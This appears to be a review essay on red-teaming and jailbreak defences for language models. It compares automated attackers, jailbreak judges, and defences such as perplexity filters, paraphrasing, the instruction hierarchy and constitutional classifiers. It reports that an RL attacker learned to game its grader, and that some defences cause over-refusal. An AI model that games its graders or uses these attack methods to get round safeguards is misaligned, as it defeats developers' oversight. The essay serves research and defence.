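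The objection is partly right, but developers can also learn from a collection of failures. Perez and colleagues traced one offensive joke to the chatbot's training data, where it appeared 546 times. A filter would have blocked the joke without showing where it came from.

The worry about fooling the classifier has held up better. Weng herself returned to it in a paper with three OpenAI colleagues. Beutel, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning*, split the work in two. A language model first writes many different goals, each with a yes-or-no question for checking whether a reply achieved it. Reinforcement learning then trains an attacker to achieve the goals. In the full version, the attacker makes several attempts per goal and earns more if the style of each differs from the previous ones. The reward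 multiplies the separate parts,

$$R = R_{\text{success}} \times R_{\text{example}} \times R_{\text{diversity}} \times R_{\text{length}},$$

so that a high score on one can't make up for a very low score on another. $R_{\text{example}}$ keeps the first attempt close to a sample attack for that goal, and $R_{\text{length}}$ discourages padding.

The target was GPT-4 Turbo. OpenAI's Moderation API, a classifier for harmful text, determined which attacks had succeeded. One comparison method was the curiosity reward from *Curiosity-driven Red-teaming for Large Language Models* (2024), which penalises attacks that resemble earlier ones.

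| Method | Variety of attacks (higher is more varied) | Success according to the Moderation API (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting only | 0.24 | 1 |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 0.02 | 96 |
| Curiosity reward | 0.08 | 69 |
| New method, single attempt | 0.11 | 89 |
| New method, several attempts, varied style | 0.14 | 79 |

As intended, the new method produces much more varied attacks, though they succeed somewhat less often. Beutel and colleagues also checked how often GPT-4 Turbo had done exactly what the goal specified. By that measure, the success rate fell to 15% for the single-attempt version and 3% for the versions with several attempts. The Moderation API's score made up half of the success reward, and the attacker had largely learned to optimize for that score instead of the goals. In a separate experiment on prompt injection, which measured success only with a question specific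 to each goal, the versions with several attempts succeeded 35% to 42% of the time.

Beutel and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker may exploit weaknesses in the grader rather than the target, and call this an open problem.

### How much the judge changes the result

Automated judges also make mistakes when nobody is training an attacker against them. Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024) measured this in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*. Five people rated 1,361 replies to jailbreak prompts on a scale from 0 (harmless) to 1 (fully jailbroken), and the researchers compared the median ratings with the judges' scores. One simple kind of judge counts a jailbreak as successful if the reply contains no refusal phrases. Its scores were on average 0.48 too high, and it ranked the jailbreaks badly, with a correlation of −0.39 with the human ranking.

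Their own judge, StrongREJECT, asks a language model whether the reply is a refusal and how specific and convincing it is:

$$\text{score} = (1 - \text{refused}) \times \frac{\text{specific} + \text{convincing}}{2}.$$

The "refused" rating is either 0 or 1, and the other two ratings run from 0 to 1. If the publisher's chatbot agrees to name the murderer but then talks only about the weather, a search for refusal phrases counts that as a successful attack, while StrongREJECT should score it near 0. StrongREJECT's average absolute error was 0.08, compared with 0.58 for the phrase search.

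Souly and colleagues found a reason for the gap besides careless judging. They sent 37 kinds of jailbreak prompt to a model without safety training, which would answer anyway. The prompts best at preventing refusals in other models tended to make this model's answers worse. GPT-4o also did worse on ordinary exam questions wrapped in such prompts. In *Jailbroken*, Wei and colleagues did not score the quality of answers, although they thought many looked accurate. Their percentages measure how often a model stopped refusing, and the share of useful answers may be lower.

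The models were still vulnerable, even though the figures for single methods were exaggerated. When Souly and colleagues took the best of the 37 prompts for each request, the average score was at least 0.95 on all three safety-trained models they tested.

Later comparisons found even larger gaps between judges. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) tested an attack that translates requests into languages with little training data, such as Zulu. A search for refusal phrases counted the attack as successful in 96.0% of cases, while a judge using StrongREJECT's instructions counted 2.7%. For one model, 31 of the 50 final answers they reviewed only translated the request back into English.

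They also studied the effect of repeated attempts. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability $p$, the chance of at least one success in $K$ attempts is

$$1 - (1-p)^K.$$

If each attempt succeeds with probability $p = 0.01$, the chance of at least one success rises from 1% for one attempt to about 60% for 90. A judge's errors accumulate in the same way. If it wrongly counts 1% of harmless replies as successes, it will make at least one such error in a batch of 100 harmless replies about 63% of the time. Nguyen and colleagues sent Llama 2 each of 50 harmful requests 100 times without any jailbreak. The phrase search counted at least one success for every request, and the stricter judge did so for half of them. Some of those successes may be errors by the judge, but one refusal is weak evidence that a model will keep refusing.

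The choice of judge can change which model looks safer. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) gave eight judges the same replies from Llama 2 and Llama 3 to GCG attacks. One of the researchers labeled the replies by hand and found little difference between the models, with success rates of 4.2% for Llama 2 and 5.0% for Llama 3. A classifier from the HarmBench benchmark made Llama 2 look more vulnerable (4.4% and 1.9%). The Moderation API gave the opposite result (3.5% and 7.7%), largely because it flagged refusals that mentioned bombs or weapons. Beutel and colleagues used the same service to count successes, though possibly in a different version.

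Better judges exist. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) compared six judges on two sets of human-labeled replies. The best, JADES, breaks a request into smaller questions and scores the reply on each. It agreed with the human labels on 92.3% of one set and 95.2% of the other. StrongREJECT came second. Judges that asked a language model for a single overall verdict did worse. On the harder set, about 35% of the replies that one of these judges counted as successes were failures according to the human labels. The judge from *JailbreakRadar* also did relatively poorly, so Chu and colleagues' percentages may be somewhat high.

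Even with a good judge, some success rates can't be compared. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that many conclusions about which attack is stronger or which system is safer rest on rates that measure different things. For example, the success rate for one attempt isn't comparable to the rate for the best of 90 attempts.

### Combining people and models

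Weng wrote in 2023 that OpenAI commonly used human experts to red-team major releases, including GPT-4 and DALL-E 3. Human testing is expensive and slow, while automated attacks tend to be repetitive. *Against The Achilles' Heel* (Lin, Mu and colleagues, 2025) describes human and automated testing as complementary, because strategies that people discover can guide an automated search, and the prompts it finds can suggest new strategies to people. The paper also mentions that OpenAI and Anthropic have their own red-teaming networks.

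The experiments in this section already relied partly on human attacks. Perez and colleagues trained their classifier on conversations from human red-teaming, and Beutel and colleagues turned requests from Anthropic's human attackers into goals for their model. The automated attacks also found things people had missed. Of the 100 phrases most strongly associated with offensive replies in Perez and colleagues' experiment, 37 never appeared in the human-written dataset.

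Of the 76 red-teaming papers that Wan and colleagues reviewed, only 13 used human annotators as judges, while 39 used classifiers and 35 used language models. Some papers used more than one. Wan and colleagues recommend checking an automated judge against a small sample of human labels and reporting what the annotators know about the subject. Annotators' knowledge was already a concern in 2022, when Ganguli and colleagues were unsure whether their crowdworkers knew enough chemistry to tell if a chatbot's dangerous instructions would work.

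## Trials of defences

Weng opens her short section on defences with a formula from research on images. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, treat the training of a robust classifier as a contest between an attacker and a developer:

$$W(x,y;\theta) = \max_{\delta\in\mathcal{S}} L(x+\delta,\, y;\, \theta), \qquad \min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}\left[W(x,y;\theta)\right].$$

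In the inner problem, on the left, the attacker has a model with weights $\theta$ and an example $x$ with correct label $y$, and looks for the change $\delta$ in a set $\mathcal{S}$ of allowed changes that raises the loss most. The result is the worst loss, $W$. (GCG lowers its loss instead, because that loss measures distance from the attacker's target.) In the outer problem, on the right, the developer chooses the weights that minimize the average of these worst losses.

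Suppose one model has an average loss of 0.1 on ordinary photographs and 5 on the worst altered versions, while another has 0.3 and 0.6. The second model is better under the formula because its loss on the worst altered versions is lower, even though ordinary training would favour the first. Adversarial training approximates the formula by attacking the model throughout training and teaching it the right answers to the altered examples.

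If the worst loss is close to zero, no allowed change can fool the model on those examples. Nobody can compute that loss exactly for a large network, so Mądry and colleagues approximated it with repeated gradient steps. They restarted the search from 100,000 random points around each of several images and reached nearly the same loss each time, which suggests that much stronger attacks are hard to find with this method. Under attack, their best networks classified 89% of handwritten digits and 46% of small colour photographs correctly. These networks had to be larger than ones that only classify ordinary images.

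### Which changes to a text should count?

For images, $\mathcal{S}$ can limit how much each pixel changes, but text has no obvious equivalent. Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues point out in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (2023) that people don't inspect the prompts a chatbot receives, so an attacker gains little by making a change invisible. The only firm limit on the attacker is the length of text the model accepts.

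Changing a request can also change the right answer. The publisher's chatbot should refuse to name the murderer in the new detective novel, but it should answer if the user adds "in *Hamlet*". The set of allowed changes would have to contain only those that leave the request forbidden, and no simple formula defines that set.

Jain and colleagues propose limiting the attacker's computation instead, measured in model evaluations. They estimate that GCG needs 100,000 to a million times as much computation as an attack on an image classifier. A defence that increases this requirement further is still useful, even if attacks remain possible. But adversarial training is impractical, because the developer must keep generating new attacks and a single GCG suffix can take hours.

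### Reminding the model to behave

The simplest defence in the post is to tell the model to be responsible. Xie, Yi and colleagues (2023), in *Defending ChatGPT against jailbreak attack via self-reminders*, put one such instruction before the user's message and another after it. They tested this with 58 jailbreak prompts from a public website, combining each with ten malicious requests and running all 580 combinations five times.

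| Model | Attack success without reminder (%) | With reminder (%) |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | 67.2 | 19.3 |
| GPT-4 | 20.0 | 4.7 |
| Vicuna-13B | 86.7 | 69.6 |
| Llama-2-13B-Chat | 14.2 | 5.0 |

Xie and colleagues kept only prompts that worked on undefended ChatGPT more than 20% of the time, so the starting figure for ChatGPT is higher than it would be for a random sample of jailbreaks, but the fall is still large. Vicuna benefited much less, probably because the reminder relies on safety training and Vicuna had little. Requests for misinformation also succeeded more often than requests for things like blackmail letters, whose harmful purpose is clear from the wording.

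Weng warns that reminders make a model too cautious, for example in creative writing. She cited a preprint by Xie and colleagues, and the journal version, published seven weeks after her post, found mild side effects. On twelve standard language tasks, the largest fall was from 72.9% to 69.0%, on judging whether one sentence follows from another. None of the tasks was creative writing, so the results don't settle her point. Xie and colleagues did notice that, with reminders, the model added uninformative remarks about its responsibilities as an AI.

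### The perplexity filter

GCG's suffixes look like gibberish, which suggests filtering out prompts that no person would write. Perplexity measures how unlikely a text is according to a language model. For a text of $n$ tokens,

$$\mathrm{ppl}(x) = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p(x_i \mid x_1,\ldots,x_{i-1})\right).$$

If the model gives every token a probability of one in ten, the perplexity is 10.

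Weng illustrates the range with *Robust Conversational Agents against Imperceptible Toxicity Triggers* (Mehrabi, Beirami and colleagues, 2022), which tested three ways to make a chatbot produce toxic replies. Universal triggers like those introduced in the 2019 study had an average perplexity of about $10^7$ under GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. GPT-2 has a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, so it gave the tokens in these triggers a far lower average probability than the 1-in-50,000 chance of drawing each at random. Adding a fluency term to the search reduced the perplexity to about $10^4$. In the third method, a dialogue model wrote whole messages that fitted the conversation, and these averaged about 160, compared with 39 for unaltered conversation. The two more fluent methods provoked toxic replies about as often as the original triggers.

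Jain and colleagues set their filter's threshold at the highest perplexity of any plain request in AdvBench. On five open models, the filter stopped at least 99% of the prompts with GCG suffixes. It also stopped about 6% of ordinary instructions, or 9% in a version that checked ten tokens at a time. A company could hardly refuse that many harmless requests, so Jain and colleagues suggest using the filter to flag prompts for a closer look.

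They also searched for suffixes with low perplexity. Most passed the simple filter, but the attack became weaker. The best variant succeeded in 52% of cases, and 32% of its prompts passed the version of the filter that checked ten tokens at a time. Weng reports this trade-off correctly.

A more basic limitation is that jailbreaks can be written in fluent text. For example, an attacker can claim to be the novel's proofreader and ask how to spell the murderer's name. The role-play prompts that Xie and colleagues collected are also mostly ordinary English. Jain and colleagues chose a threshold that lets every plain harmful request in AdvBench through, so their filter detects strange text, and the model's safety training has to handle harmful intent.

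### Rewriting the prompt

Another defence damages the suffix before the model reads it. Jain and colleagues had GPT-3.5 paraphrase each prompt, which usually removed the suffix but kept the request.

They also tried retokenisation, which leaves the text alone but splits it into smaller tokens, so that "studying" might become "study" and "ing". A tokeniser builds long tokens by merging short ones, and this method randomly skips some of the merges. Weng describes it as dropping a percentage of tokens, but that would delete parts of the prompt. The idea is that an adversarial suffix may depend on an exact sequence of tokens, while the model can still understand ordinary text that has been split differently.

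| Defence | Attack success, Vicuna-7B (%) | Attack success, Guanaco-7B (%) | Cost for ordinary requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79 | 95–96 | None |
| Simple perplexity filter | 0 | 0 | Blocks 11% (Vicuna) and 6% (Guanaco) |
| Paraphrasing | 5 | 33 | Answer quality falls by about 10% and 15% |
| Retokenisation, skipping 40% of merges | 52 | 52 | Share of answers preferred to a reference falls from 54% to 48% and from 53% to 49% |

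Paraphrasing cut the attack's success rate on both models to near the rates for plain requests, which were 5% and 31%. On Alpaca, a third model, success fell only from 96% to 88%, because Alpaca answered 95% of harmful requests even without a suffix. Weng says paraphrasing may have a "small" effect on ordinary performance, which understates the 10% to 15% loss. Jain and colleagues also showed that an attacker who has the paraphraser's weights can defeat this defence.

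Weng writes that retokenisation cut attack success from "90+% down to 40%". The paper's table gives 52% for both models, and Vicuna started at 79%. On a third model, Falcon, success rose from 70% to 78%. Retokenisation also made Vicuna slightly more likely to answer harmful requests that had no suffix, which suggests that its safety training depended partly on words being split in the usual way.

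### Adversarial training without the attacks

Weng calls adversarial training the most common defence and says people consider it the strongest. The experiment she cites, by Jain and colleagues, isn't a fair test of it. Generating GCG suffixes during training would have taken too much computation, so they trained Llama-1-7B on ordinary instructions mixed with harmful prompts that people had written for Anthropic's red-teaming study. The harmful prompts made up a fifth of the examples.

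The first method trained the model to refuse the harmful prompts. GCG still succeeded 96% of the time, the same rate as when the training data had no harmful prompts. When an already trained model instead received 500 extra training steps, success on plain requests fell from 95% to 89%, but success with a suffix was still 95%.

The second method also pushed the model away from the bad answers in the red-teaming data. The model began repeating single words, even when Jain and colleagues reduced the harmful share to 5%, and they reported no success rates for this method because it was unusable. Weng attributes a "tiny" drop in attack success to it, but that drop comes from the first method.

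### Attackers who know the defence

Most of these trials used attacks designed before the defence existed. A real attacker can study the defence and change tactics, which researchers call an adaptive attack. A developer who trains a model to refuse 100 known prompts and then tests it on similar ones learns little about what an attacker will try next.

Schwinn, Dobre and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Large Language Models*, got past a newly published defence in less than a day. The defence had a mathematical guarantee, but the guarantee covered one form of attack and they used another. The defence failed because it did not properly define the changes an attacker could make. They gave a single demonstration and did not measure how often the attack works.

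*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) used adaptive attacks to test 12 defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although most had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations. The rate rose from about 1% to over 95% for two defences that add text to the prompt, and from 2% to 96% for one that trains the model to resist prompt injection. Four defences used separate detectors, and 71% of attacks succeeded against the best of these. People did better than the automated methods, beating every defence they faced in a competition with more than 500 participants.

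The self-reminder was not among the 12 defences tested. Xie and colleagues had tried two hand-written adaptive attacks on it and found it generally robust, but that is a weak test compared with the attacks used on the 12.

Nasr and colleagues deliberately gave the attacker every advantage, including plenty of computing power and, for the detectors, the detector's confidence score after each attempt. A company can hide that score and suspend accounts that keep triggering the detector, so a 90% success rate doesn't mean that nine in ten casual attempts would work against a deployed product. But the original near-zero figures are almost useless for predicting how the defences would hold up against a serious attacker.

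### Teaching models whose instructions come first

Six months after the post, Weng co-wrote a paper proposing a different kind of defence. *The Instruction Hierarchy* (Wallace, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) argues that models are easy to attack because they give the same weight to all the text they receive. Its scheme gives priority to the developer's system message, then the user's message, then material from outside sources such as web pages.

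Using training data written by language models, Wallace and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 Turbo to follow lower-priority instructions that fit the higher-priority ones, and to answer as if it had never seen those that conflict. Robustness was up to 63% higher than in a version trained without these examples. It was over 30% higher on jailbreaks, which they had left out of the training data to test whether the training would generalize. The model refused more harmless requests on two tests, both full of prompts designed to provoke such mistakes. Wallace and colleagues expected it to remain vulnerable to powerful attacks.

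A successor from OpenAI writes the rule as an equation. Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, start with the set of all possible responses, $R_0$, and go through the sources of instructions from the highest priority to the lowest. Let $A_i$ be the set of responses that satisfy source $i$. If some response lies in both $R_{i-1}$ and $A_i$, the model keeps only the responses they share:

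$$R_i = R_{i-1}\cap A_i.$$

If they share none, the model ignores source $i$ and $R_i = R_{i-1}$.

The publisher's system message forbids the model to name the murderer. If a user asks for answers in Spanish, the model can follow both instructions. If a user demands the murderer's name, it can't follow both, so it should ignore the demand.

Guo and colleagues also came closer to solving the inner problem in Mądry's formula. During training, an attacking model writes a conflicting message, tries it on the current version of the model being trained, and revises it using the result. The attacks therefore get harder to resist as the trained model improves. A short program grades each answer, for instance by checking whether it contains a secret PIN, so the model isn't trained against a judge it could learn to fool.

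They applied this to GPT-5-Mini. Against human testers who adapted their attacks to it, the model withstood 88.2% of attacks, up from 63.8%, so roughly one in eight still worked. With a safety policy in the system message, unsafe behaviour fell from 6.6% to 0.7%. Scores on science and mathematics held steady, but the model's win rate in chat against an older OpenAI model fell from 71% to 66%.

Deployed systems may need to rank instructions more finely. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) counts five levels in OpenAI's published rules for its models. In *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents* (2026), every model tested became less accurate as the number of levels rose from 6 to 12, though the number of conflicting instructions also rose.

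Guan and colleagues at OpenAI have also trained models to reason about written safety rules before answering, a method they call deliberative alignment. Later work, including *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026), tries to reduce the unsafe behaviour that these models retain from their base models.

### Putting classifiers around the model

Anthropic's main published defence adds classifiers that can block a chat model's inputs and outputs, without changing the model itself. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) write a list of permitted and forbidden topics, which they call a constitution, and use a language model to generate training examples from it. One classifier reads the user's prompt. Another scores the answer token by token and can stop it partway. The classifiers are meant to block universal jailbreaks, which are single strategies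 that get detailed answers to most questions in a dangerous field, such as chemical weapons.

Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype guarded by classifiers and offered up to $15,000. In more than 3,000 estimated hours, none got answers to all ten test questions with even half the detail an unguarded model would give. But the prototype also refused far too many harmless requests. A later version was practical to run. On automated tests, the guarded model refused over 95% of jailbreak attempts, compared with 14% without the classifiers. It refused an extra 0.38% of ordinary traffic and used 23.7% more compute to answer. The human testing and the low refusal rate come from different systems, so it would be wrong to quote them together.

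*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports further testing of a system of the 2025 type, which found 13 serious vulnerabilities in 695,000 attempts. Four were universal jailbreaks that produced answers at least half as detailed as an unguarded model's. The researchers replaced the prompt classifier with one that reads the prompt and the answer together, and testers found 2 vulnerabilities in 226,000 attempts. That is about half the rate, but the counts are small enough that the difference could be chance. If vulnerabilities turn up at random and the new system were no better, testers would still find two or fewer about a fifth of the time.

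This classifier needed 50% more computation than the earlier pair, so most of the later work went into reducing that. The final system first checks every exchange with a probe, a very small classifier that reuses numbers the chat model has already computed. It sends only suspicious exchanges to a larger classifier. The system needs one-fortieth of the computation of the first version that read prompt and answer together. In a trial where it ran without blocking anything, it flagged 0.05% of real exchanges.

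In more than 1,700 hours of testing, nobody found a jailbreak that made the model answer all eight test questions in as much detail as an unguarded model would. An intermediate version of the defence had passed the same test in Anthropic's paid programme, but experts outside the programme then broke it with automated tools and a lot of effort.

These are the best results of any defence described here, and the attackers were free to adapt. However, Anthropic was testing its own system, and the tests cover weapons capable of mass harm. A jailbreak that produces a phishing email falls outside that constitution, so stopping it still depends on the model's safety training. Both companies' figures date from early 2026 at the latest, and models released since then need to be tested separately.
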